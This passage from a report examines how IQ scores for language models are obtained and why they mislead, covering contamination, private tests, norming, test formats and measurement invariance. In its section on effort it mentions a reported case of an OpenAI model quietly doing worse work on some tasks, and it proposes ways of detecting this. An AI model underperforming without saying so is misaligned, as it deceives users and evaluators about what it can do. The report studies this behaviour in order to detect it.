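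Some models also give different answers to the same question for no obvious reason. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's exam, which checks whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. A model that fails on a variation may be unreliable rather than reliant on memorised answers. Anyone who alters questions to look for memorisation should therefore repeat the original questions just as often, to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

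The specific wrong answers a model gives can be better evidence of memorization than a lower score. If the tester changes one shape in a matrix puzzle so that a different option becomes correct, and the model still picks the old answer, memorization is a likely explanation. A model that was only confused by the change would spread its errors over all the wrong options.

When questions have publication dates, testers can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Shortly after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the programmer Horace He gave it some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the older ones is 1 in 184,756.

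Luck can't explain that, but the recent problems might have been harder. Later that year, Manley Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign that the model had seen the questions, using problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Among problems from before the training cutoff, GPT-4 was more likely to solve those that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. This relationship disappeared among later problems, which a general rise in difficulty would not explain.

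Comparison by date fails if the tester doesn't know the model's true training cutoff, or if the developer has continued to train the model on newer data. It is also useless if the model can search the web during the test. The method needs a steady supply of new questions with known publication dates, which most intelligence tests don't have because publishers revise them only every decade or so.

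The last method is to search the training data for the questions. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-3 in 2020, mainly by looking for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training data. They had meant to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. A match shows that the question was in the data, but not that the model memorized it. Finding no match doesn't rule out that the question was in the data, because this kind of search missed the reworded questions that Yang and colleagues used, and a search for words won't find a puzzle that consists of a picture. Outsiders can rarely search the training data, since most developers don't release it. They can search the public web for the questions, but finding them there shows only that a model could have been trained on them.

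### Tracking AI's public and private tests

Maxim Lott's website *Tracking AI* regularly tests AI models and keeps a searchable database of their answers. Its public IQ test comes from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs, and has 35 pattern puzzles, which people get 25 minutes to solve. On its page *IQ testing*, Mensa Norway invites applicants to use this online test as practice for its similar supervised test, so some human test takers have practised too. The puzzles were online years before the models that Lott tests existed, so a comparison by date is impossible.

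In 2024, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 public Mensa puzzles correctly, far more than earlier models. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, Lott then wrote a new set of questions and kept it offline, and o1 stayed well ahead of the other models on it. If o1's lead had come from having seen the Mensa puzzles, the lead should have disappeared on the new questions.

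In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test, averaged over seven runs, and 116 on the private one, as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported. Memory is one possible source of the 20-point difference, and there are at least three others.

The private test may not be as hard as the Mensa test. Lott designed it to be, according to TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, but a puzzle writer can only predict difficulty until people take both tests. Another problem is norming, which converts the number of right answers into an IQ. The public scores that Tracking AI gives to models rise by three points per puzzle (6 right answers give 64, 34 give 148 and 35 give 151). If the private test uses a similar scale and its author misjudged the average person's result by two puzzles, every private score is off by 6 points.

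The gap may also partly reflect luck in which puzzles ended up in which test. On the three-point scale, o3's scores correspond to about 30 and 23 right answers. If the private test also has 35 puzzles, and both sets are random draws from a large pool of similar ones, the gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of 20 is only two standard errors from zero. Averaging over seven runs doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same puzzles. Carefully matching the two sets for difficulty would reduce it.

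To isolate the effect of exposure, testers would need people who had seen neither test to take both. Write $M$ for the model's scores and $H$ for the people's average scores. The estimate is the model's gap minus the people's gap:

$$C = (M_{\text{public}} - M_{\text{private}}) - (H_{\text{public}} - H_{\text{private}}).$$

The raw 20-point gap between o3's scores on the public and private tests can overstate or understate the effect of exposure, because the tests may differ in difficulty. If people average 112 on the public test and 100 on the private one, the private test is 12 points harder, and exposure could account for only 8 of the 20 points. If they average 100 on the public test and 106 on the private one, the private test is 6 points easier, and the estimated effect of exposure rises to 26 points.

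Half the people should take the public test first and half the private test first. If everyone started with the public test, practice would raise their private scores (by about 3.5 points, if Kulik's average for parallel tests applies), and the estimate of $C$ would be too high by the same amount. The people chosen should also score near 116 on the private test, as o3 did, because a difference in difficulty that greatly affects an average person's score may hardly affect the score of someone who solves nearly everything.

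Even then, the subtraction is valid only if, without exposure, the two tests would differ by as much for models as for people. They might not, because in his early tests Lott described the puzzles to the models in words, and a private puzzle that a person takes in at a glance may be awkward to describe. The best control, which only o3's developer could make, would be a model identical to o3 except that every trace of the Mensa puzzles had been removed from its training data.

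Scores have since risen on both tests. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* (2026) reported a score of 150 on the public test. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported that several versions of GPT-5.6 reached 136 on the private test in July 2026. They were the first models to pass 130 on that test, and Claude 5 Fable was next at 130. OpenAI's models thus gained 20 points on unpublished puzzles in about fifteen months. Exposure to the Mensa puzzles may have raised o3's public score, but it can't explain this gain unless some of the private puzzles closely resemble them.

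*门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase), reports that one GPT-5.6 version, Sol, scored 145 on the public test. That is 9 points above its score of 136 on the private test, a gap less than half of o3's. The smaller gap may not mean less contamination, because the public test has a maximum of 151, so a model that scored 136 on the private test could not have shown a gap of more than 15.

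| Model | Public | Private | Gap | Points below 151, public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 | 15 and 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 136 | 9 | 6 and 15 |

If the private test has the same maximum score as the public one, o3 lost 43% as many points on the public test as on the private test, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 40% as many. The formula at the start of this section predicts similar percentages for two models that remember the same share of answers and differ only in reasoning. The percentages would also be similar if neither model remembered anything and the public puzzles were easier. The gap between public and private scores is smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol mainly because it lost fewer points on both tests.

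By September 2026 the public test no longer distinguished between the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of GPT-6 Astra that works from the images had solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven runs. 网易 reports that nearly every model solved the first ten puzzles, but only five solved the last one and only two solved puzzle 33. If most models had memorised an answer key, they would have done about as well on the later, harder puzzles as on the first ten. The drop is therefore evidence against most models having memorised all the answers, but it doesn't show what the two perfect scorers had seen.

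It may not remain true of future models. The same article printed puzzle 33 and, a little further down, the correct answer.

### What private questions leave unsolved

Unless a model runs on the tester's own computers, running a private test sends its questions to the company that operates the model, and the tester has to trust the company not to keep them for training. Testers can replace the questions from time to time, but then they need new evidence that the old and new sets are equally hard. DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1*, a Chinese news summary from September 2026, mentions a new confidential test for checking the two perfect scores. Without such evidence, results from a new set can't be put on the same graph as the 136 from July.

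Practice on the question type is a harder problem, because keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent it. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the test taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the change to a new grid. Its creator, François Chollet, told Sherwood News that it is "designed to resist memorization" and that each task is unique. Language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on questions that were not public, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote in his announcement that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set (quoted in Willison, 2024).

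OpenAI broke no rule by training o3 on the public puzzles, which exist for that purpose. o3 could not have got its scores by remembering answers, because it was scored on different puzzles. But we can't tell from the result how much of the jump came from better general reasoning and how much from practice with coloured grids. Finding out would require testing two copies of the model, one trained with the public puzzles and one without. The comparison with humans has the same problem, because Chollet meant the puzzles to require no special training, and most people who attempt them have had none.

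Testers could narrow the difference by giving people a lot of practice too. If a hundred practice puzzles with explanations raise people's scores by 10 points, comparing the model with unpractised people overstates its relative performance by about 10 points. However, people stop improving after a while, and no one can work through a million puzzles. Testers could also invent a question type that nobody has practised. This works once or perhaps twice, because developers then know about the new type and can generate examples of it.

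The rule about coaching that Cronbach and Meehl passed on stays useful for longer, because it still works when the test taker has practised. For a model, this means checking whether training that raises the score on private matrix puzzles also raises performance on a criterion task that looks nothing like them, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few recorded matches. If only the matrix score improves, a higher IQ on that test is no reason to expect the model to do better on other tasks.

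## Giving the test and turning answers into an IQ

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults, comes with a manual that sets out the examiner's words, the order of the questions and the time limits. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) tested people online through a shared screen but still followed the manual on all three. The norm group took the test with the same wording, order and time limits, so a tester who changes any of them can't be sure that the norms still apply.

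### Following the manual with a language model

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave most of the Wechsler scale to ten language models. They turned each question into a prompt, kept the manual's instructions almost word for word, and had two clinical psychologists mark the answers. Some instructions didn't suit a chatbot. When told to listen to a list of digits, models sometimes replied that they were listening, or that they were text-based and couldn't hear. An examiner would explain the task again to a child who said that, but the researchers gave the models no further instructions.

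The researchers could not give other parts of the scale. One subtest has people arrange real blocks, so the researchers used a permitted substitute, a puzzle about balancing scales. They found no faithful way to give the processing speed subtests, in which people scan or copy symbols against the clock, and left them out. The full-scale IQ requires those subtests, so the study reports no full-scale IQ for any model, only index scores for groups of subtests.

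Time limits make it harder to compare people with models, even on tests that aren't meant to measure speed. Mensa Norway's test allows 25 minutes for 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds each, and many people would solve more with an hour. A model's speed depends on the computers it runs on, so it can double without any change in the answers. The nearest equivalent to a time limit is a cap on how much text the model may write while working on a problem, but nobody knows what cap corresponds to 25 minutes. A higher cap doesn't always help. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that models did better on multiple-choice matrix puzzles in text form with their written reasoning switched off.

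They also gave the models the same text puzzles with and without answer options. With eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% and GPT-5 solved 54%, a difference well within chance for 200 puzzles. When the models had to write the missing cell themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%, so the format determined whether the two models appeared about equal or 22 percentage points apart.

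The tester also has to decide how to score refusals. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) put 180 questionnaire items to 41 models under three sets of instructions, and 1.2% of the 22,140 responses were blank, refused or unreadable. The rate was 1.9% with neutral instructions and 0.7% with instructions to simulate a human. The study filled the gaps with the average response to each item, which is reasonable for a questionnaire but would give models unearned points on an ability test. Marking a refusal as wrong can make the score too low, since it treats unwillingness as inability. On a scale like Tracking AI's, a single refusal would lower a model's score by 3 IQ points, so the tester should at least report the number of refusals.

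### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

Six of the ten models in the 2024 Wechsler study could process images. On perceptual reasoning, the index built from picture puzzles, five of them scored between 50 and 58, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81. The six scored 114 to 145 on verbal comprehension and 139 to 150 on working memory. GPT-4 Turbo's highest and lowest index scores were 100 points apart, a gap found in about one person in a thousand in the norm sample.

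These results are out of date, but people still report them as current. In the abstract of a follow-up, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues report near-floor perceptual reasoning in "leading multimodal models", but they again gave the Wechsler subtests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that generation.

A low score on a picture puzzle can come from poor reasoning or poor sight. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that giving such puzzles to a model that sees badly is as unfair as giving them to a visually impaired person. It cites an experiment in which one model described the picture and another reasoned from the description. Using a better describer improved the results significantly, even though the reasoning model stayed the same.

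Testers can describe the puzzle in words instead, as Lott did in his early tests, but this changes the puzzle. A description such as "three black triangles, then two, then one" can make it easier, because the writer has already noticed that the number of triangles matters, which is a large part of the solution. Words can also make a puzzle harder. In small pilots by Haznitrama and colleagues, with nine people for each answer format, people solved only 43% to 44% of the text matrices, while people in an earlier study had solved 81% of the picture matrices. The two sets contained different puzzles, so wording may not be the whole reason. In either case, norms from people who looked at pictures don't apply to a model that was given descriptions.

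To measure how much pictures lower a model's score, a tester needs the same problem as text and as a picture. The 2026 follow-up did this with balance-scale puzzles, using the same equations in both versions. Across six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, scores on the text version quickly approached full marks, while scores on the picture version rose much more slowly. *TokenSwap* (2026) found that models trained to reason in writing before answering lost about 10 percentage points on average when images replaced part of the text, and that other models often lost more than 15.

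How much a model's score drops when it works from pictures instead of text now varies a good deal. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, pairs each figure with a description written by its makers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two Chinese models scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures than with the descriptions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored slightly higher. On Tracking AI's private puzzles, according to ETtoday, the version of GPT-5.6 that worked from images scored 136, the same as the versions that worked from text. The best models therefore no longer fail nearly all picture puzzles, as models did in 2024, but many models still do worse with pictures.

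### Subtests that lose their difficulty

In the Wechsler digit span subtest, the examiner reads out a list of digits and the person has to repeat it from memory, whereas a language model can copy it from its input. All ten models in the 2024 study repeated nine digits, the longest list in the subtest, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 manage. Repeating the digits backwards takes some processing even when the list is in the input. Gemini Nano, one of the ten and a small model designed to run on devices, got no further than three digits backwards, and about 98% of people that age do at least as well.

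*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested digit span in nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in 50 people. Every model recalled lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while the people averaged 6.88. Asking the models to imitate a person with a limited memory mostly made little difference. Their scores came much closer to people's when each model had to save what it read as notes, limited to four entries, and answer from the notes alone. This restores the task's demand on memory, though the models still didn't always forget the same things as people.

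Testers can also lengthen the lists. The 2026 follow-up used lists of up to 1,600 items, which can separate models that all reach the human ceiling. However, a model's failure at 1,600 items may have nothing to do with what limits a person at seven items.

Knowledge tests have lost difficulty in a similar way. All ten models in the 2024 study scored 18 or 19 out of 19 on general information, including Gemini Nano, which scored 1 on explaining what two words have in common. In the 2026 battery, a vocabulary test progressed from common words to rare ones, as human tests do, but the models did no worse on the rare words. We can infer very little from a model knowing a rare word, though in a person it is a sign of wide reading.

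Removing one difficulty from a test sometimes introduces another. In a task that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.900 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.981 with one, so about four fifths of the points they had lost were due to memory. The models always had the record, but several couldn't use it and so scored close to zero on the harder picture version.

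### One attempt or many

The people in a norm group take the test once, but a model can take it a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs if each run starts afresh. The model's average score over runs can fairly be compared with human norms because it estimates how a typical single attempt would go. Its best score is too high for that comparison. If a model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 IQ points, its best score in seven runs will be, on average, 5.4 points above its mean.

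A few runs may not be enough to estimate a model's score precisely. On the easy picture version of the box search, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The standard error of that average is 0.22, so we can conclude only that the model's performance was neither perfect nor hopeless.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model gets the same easy question right every time. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures this with 544 simple prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Under the strict score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in every repeated run.

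Two models can both have 97% accuracy but differ in how consistently they answer the same question. If each of the first model's answers has an independent 3% risk of error, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time. If the second model always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the others, it will answer the same 97% correctly however many times the tester repeats them.

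The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. They also got at least one answer right in every family, but their strict scores were only 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader but overstates its error rate by concluding that it gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong. The missing 7.6% are question families in which the model made at least one error, and its error rate on single answers is much lower. DeepMind also kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so error rates on easy questions in general should be lower still.

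Reliability in this sense differs from the $\rho$ of classical test theory. A model that failed every question every time would be perfectly consistent. $\rho$ instead depends on how much test takers differ, and the top five hardly differ in single-answer accuracy. Consistency still matters for an IQ test. In many Wechsler subtests, an adult starts partway through and, after getting the first questions right, receives credit for the easier ones that were skipped. This saves time with people, who seldom fail a question much easier than those they have just solved. A model may be less consistent, so the examiner should ask it the easier questions too.

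### Whether the test taker is trying

An IQ is supposed to show the best a person can do, so the examiner assumes full effort. Researchers disagree about how much effort affects ordinary volunteers' scores. Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2011) pooled experiments that offered rewards for good performance and found an average gain of 0.64 standard deviations, nearly 10 IQ points. But some of those experiments were by Stephen Breuning, who had pleaded guilty in 1988 to charges over false research data. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) found only a minor effect of effort among healthy adults.

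Some people have a reason to do badly, such as a claim for compensation after a head injury. To catch the less skilled fakers, psychologists show the person 50 drawings, then present each one beside a new drawing and ask which is familiar. Someone with no memory of the drawings would guess and get about 25 right. Guessing produces 15 or fewer only about three times in a thousand, so a person who scores 15 has probably recognised the drawings and chosen the wrong ones on purpose.

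The assumption of effort needs checking for models too. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A tester can look for scores below chance, but that would miss a model that dropped from 90% to 70% on puzzles with eight options, where chance is 12.5%. Giving matched sets of questions with different stated purposes is a more sensitive check. If the score depends on the stated purpose, the test can't be measuring ability alone.

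### From points to an IQ

On the Wechsler tests, the examiner looks up the points on each subtest in a norm table for the person's age to get a scaled score. Scaled scores have a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a usual maximum of 19. The examiner then adds the scaled scores and looks up the sum in a second table to get the index.

The first table requires the test-taker's age, which makes no sense for a model. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues chose the norms for ages 25 to 29. Older people on average solve fewer picture puzzles, so norms for 75-year-olds would have given the same answers a higher perceptual index.

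The second table has human correlations built into it. If $k$ subtests all correlate at $r$ in the norm group, and a test taker's average standing on them is $\bar z$ standard deviations above the mean, the combined score is

$$IQ = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\bar z}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}}.$$

The denominator is less than 1 unless the subtests correlate perfectly, because fewer people excel at two things than at one. The working memory index combines digit span and arithmetic. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula comes within a point of the indexes in the 2024 study:

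| Digit span | Arithmetic | Index in the study | Index by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 95 | 94 |
| 19 | 15 | 139 | 139 |
| 19 | 17 | 145 | 145 |
| 19 | 19 | 150 | 150 |

A model with the maximum score on both subtests gets a combined score of 150 because few people do that well on both. The same answers would give 164 if the two skills were uncorrelated among people, and 145 if they were perfectly correlated. The rarity of the combination among people is irrelevant for a model that repeats digits by copying them.

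The table also shows how much one question near the ceiling can affect the index. None of the ten models had an arithmetic score of 16 or 18. That would make sense if one more right answer adds two scaled points at the top of the norm table, where few people score. In that case, a single arithmetic problem moves the index by 5 or 6 points, so one calculation error could lower it from 150 to 145.

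The table for converting raw scores to IQs gives no IQ above its last row. *Sources of Inequality at Birth* (2026) describes an older test with this limit, the Henmon–Nelson, in which Wisconsin pupils had 30 minutes to answer 90 questions. The testers converted raw scores to IQs by centile rank, and the results ran from 61 to 145. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a pupil's ability, because the pupil can rank no higher than the top, even if they could have answered another 90 harder questions.

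IQs calculated by extending the scale beyond the norm group's scores are poorly supported. For example, if we use the average digit span of 6.88 from Wang and colleagues and assume a standard deviation of 1.3, a model that repeats 20 digits has an IQ of 251, and DD, the student who learned to repeat 106 digits, has an IQ of 1,244. Smaller extrapolations give more plausible numbers but have no better support. On a bell curve, only one person in a billion has an IQ of 190 or higher, so no norm group will ever include enough such people to show what they can do that someone with an IQ of 170 can't.

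### IQ points without an IQ test

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, launched the website AI IQ in May 2026. It assigns IQs to more than 50 language models based on their AI benchmark results, without giving them an IQ test. GPT-5.5 led at launch with about 136. As VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains, the site uses 12 benchmarks, such as FrontierMath for advanced mathematics and SWE-Bench Verified for programming. It converts each result into IQ points with a "hand-calibrated" curve, groups the scores into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, and averages the four.

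The curves take the place of a norm group. No representative sample of adults has taken FrontierMath, and if one did, nearly everyone would score zero, so the results couldn't distinguish an IQ of 90 from one of 120. Shea therefore had to judge what IQ to assign to each benchmark result. Some of these judgments are cautious, such as setting lower ceilings for benchmarks that are easy or prone to contamination, and penalizing missing results. But the site hasn't published the data and exact calculations behind the curves, so outsiders can't check them. If an equally sensible person drew the mathematics curves 20 points lower, every model's IQ would fall by 5 points.

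Averaging is also the wrong way to combine IQs. If four human indexes correlate at 0.5, a person with 136 on each has an overall IQ of about 146 by the formula above, because so few people score that high on all four. So the site's average would not be on the IQ scale even if its curves were perfect.

AI IQ's estimates can differ greatly from scores on an actual test. The site puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 75, whereas the same model got 136, 150 and 50 on the Wechsler subtests. None of these numbers is a better estimate of the model's "real" IQ, since they come from different tasks and conversions. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site calls the IQ a metaphor.

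Models can be ranked without the IQ metaphor. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one number. It estimates the benchmarks' difficulty statistically from models that have taken several of them, and says that its scale is arbitrary. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A buyer can use those numbers to see which model is ahead, and has no reason to think that a model with a score of 130 does better than 98% of people, as an IQ of 130 would imply.

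## Checking that a test measures the same thing in people and in language models

Anyone who calculates a language model's IQ from human norms assumes that each subtest depends on ability in the same way in the model as in a person. Psychologists have to check the same kind of assumption, known as measurement invariance, when they translate a test or compare age groups.

### Intercepts and loadings

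The usual model describes a test taker's score on subtest $j$ as

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j,$$

or score = intercept + loading × ability + error. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the average score of test takers whose ability $\eta$ is zero on the chosen scale, so an easier subtest has a higher intercept. The model of $g$ at the start of this report had no intercept because it gave every test a mean of 0. With two populations the intercepts matter, because a subtest can be easier for one population than for the other at the same level of ability.

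Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the requirements of the one before it.

| Level | What must be equal | What a tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests depend on which factors | How the subtests group together, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each population, and how strongly ability predicts something else |
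| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average ability of people and of models |

Configural invariance would fail if, for example, picture puzzles clustered with reasoning problems given in words among people but formed a separate cluster among models, because models differ mainly in how well they process images. A "reasoning" score would then combine different abilities in the two populations.

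Metric invariance would fail if digit span had a loading of 0.6 among people but close to 0 among models, which can copy the digits from their input. Recalling two extra digits would then be a sign of higher ability in a person but almost no evidence of it in a model. If the loadings are equal, a tester can compare the gap in ability between two models with the gap between two people, or compare how strongly ability predicts performance at some job in each group.

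Even if the loadings are equal, a higher average score doesn't show that models are more able than people, because the intercepts may differ. ETS's *How do we evaluate large language models* gives an example. Test designers measuring critical thinking might allow for differences in how well people read but assume that everyone can count and knows the compass directions. Language models read very well but may lack some of those basic skills. A long-winded question could therefore be easier for a model, and a question about a map easier for a person, even if both are equally good at critical thinking.

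*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore requires at least scalar invariance to compare human and model scores directly. For answers on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, the equivalent requirement is threshold invariance, which means that respondents in both populations move from one answer to the next at the same level of the trait.

### Testing the levels in order

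The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher gives the battery to a sample of people and a sample of models and specifies which subtests depend on which factors. Software then estimates the intercepts, loadings and error variances that best reproduce each group's means and correlations. In the first run, the two groups share only the pattern of factors. The second run also requires equal loadings across the groups, and the third adds equal intercepts.

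Each restriction can only make the fit worse, so researchers check how much worse it gets. A chi-square test compares this loss of fit with the loss expected by chance. Many researchers also reject a level if the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, drops by more than 0.01, a rule that Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002.

To see what unequal intercepts do to an IQ, take a battery of four subtests that all correlate at 0.5. This is a realistic figure, since *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024) puts the average correlation between cognitive tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose the models have exactly the same ability as the people, but one subtest is 2 standard deviations easier for them. The models then average 2 on that subtest and 0 on the other three, for a mean standing of 0.5. By the formula for combining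 subtests, the models' average IQ is

$$100 + 15 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + 3 \times 0.5}{4}}} = 109.5.$$

The models score 9.5 points higher than people even though the two groups have the same ability. A real difference in ability could produce the same composite score. With correlations of 0.5 between subtests, each loading is about 0.71, so models whose ability was 0.71 standard deviations higher would score 0.5 standard deviations higher on every subtest and would also get a composite of 109.5.

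The differences in subtest means distinguish the two cases. They are 2, 0, 0 and 0 in one case and 0.5 on every subtest in the other. When the software has to use equal intercepts, it can explain these differences only by a difference in ability. That explanation fits exactly when the difference is 0.5 on every subtest. When the differences are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the closest the software can get is still 0.5 on every subtest, which misses the easy subtest by 1.5 and each of the others by 0.5, so the model fits very poorly.

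The means 2, 0, 0 and 0 would also arise if the models were 2.8 standard deviations more able than people and the other three subtests were each 2 standard deviations harder for them. Collecting more data can't settle which explanation is right, because four differences in means can't determine both four differences in intercepts and a difference in ability. The tester has to assume that some subtests are equally hard for both groups at the same ability, and use those subtests as the anchor for the comparison. If three subtests agree and one doesn't, it seems reasonable to use the three as the anchor.

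Models' profiles have often had no such majority. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored far above the human average on the verbal and working memory parts of the Wechsler scale and far below it on the picture puzzles. If models in general had this profile, their estimated ability would be much higher than people's if the comparison were anchored on the verbal subtests, and much lower if it were anchored on the picture puzzles. Researchers would have to justify their choice of anchor with an argument about what the subtests require.

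### Comparing single questions

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for one population than for another at the same level of ability. A difference in pass rates alone doesn't show DIF, because the more able group should do better on every question. Testers therefore compare people and models with matching scores on the remaining questions.

The Mantel-Haenszel test does this by sorting test takers into bands. In the following invented example, it uses two bands for one question:

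| Score on the other questions | People, right and wrong | Models, right and wrong | Odds for people ÷ odds for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 and 60 | 2 and 6 | 3 |
| High | 36 and 4 | 24 and 8 | 3 |

Overall, 65% of the models and 60% of the people get the question right, so it looks slightly easier for models. But most of the models are in the high band, and within each band the models do worse. The test combines the bands by taking a weighted average of the ratios in the last column. For band $k$, call that ratio $\text{OR}_k$, and let $b_k$ be the number of people who answered wrong, $c_k$ the number of models that answered right, and $n_k$ the number of test takers of both kinds. The combined odds ratio is

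$$\overline{\text{OR}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\text{OR}_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{b_k c_k}{n_k},$$

which is 3 here. A chi-square test then checks whether the ratio differs from 1 by more than chance. By the conventions of the Educational Testing Service, a ratio below 1.5 (or above 1/1.5 in the other direction) is negligible, and a ratio of 2 or more is large.

A single ratio is misleading if a question favours models among low scorers and people among high scorers, since the two effects can cancel. Logistic regression allows for this. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer from the score on the other questions, $R$, and from group membership, $G$ (0 for a person, 1 for a model):

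$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{right}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G).$$

If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ measures how much easier or harder the question is for models than for people at every level of ability, much like an unequal intercept. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, success on the question depends more steeply on ability in one group, like an unequal loading.

Both methods also have the anchor problem, because they match test takers by their scores on the other questions. If 30 of an exam's 40 questions were in a model's training data, its high score on those 30 will count as ability, and the 10 new questions will then appear unfairly hard for it. So a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can find questions that behave differently from the rest, but it can't show which ones are sound.

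### Evidence from exams

The most direct evidence comes from Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues' *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026). They applied both methods to six chatbots, from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each chatbot 20 times on two multiple-choice tests. One test had 22 chemistry questions that 931 high school students had answered. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken.

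On the chemistry test, the students and the chatbots had similar average pass rates per question, 71% and 76%, but they did poorly on different questions. On question 16, about a series of changes to a solution, 43% of the students and 92% of the chatbot runs were right. On question 6, which has a diagram of particles, the figures were 92% and 48%. Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the two groups' pass rates is −0.07. With so few questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, but even 0.4 would be a poor match.

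Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Four of the flagged chemistry questions favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. To check how often the methods raise false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test takers, 50 times for each test. Logistic regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it was unstable mainly for three questions that hardly correlated with the rest, one of which was among the ten flagged earlier. The Mantel-Haenszel test was noisier, with false alarms on several questions in 8% to 10% of the trials.

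The paper's Mantel-Haenszel results include all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but each in the opposite direction. For example, they show question 16 as a disadvantage for the chatbots, although more than twice as many chatbots as people got it right. Because all 20 are reversed, the cause looks much more like swapped labels than the disagreement between methods that Zeinfeld and colleagues describe.

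A bigger weakness is that the 120 runs came from only six chatbots, so they aren't independent as 120 separate test takers would be. If half the variance lies between the chatbots, the runs carry about as much information as 11 independent cases, so the significance tests give p-values that are too small. The check with random groups doesn't reveal this, because those groups consisted of separate people. A fairer check would use six students, with each one's answers copied 20 times.

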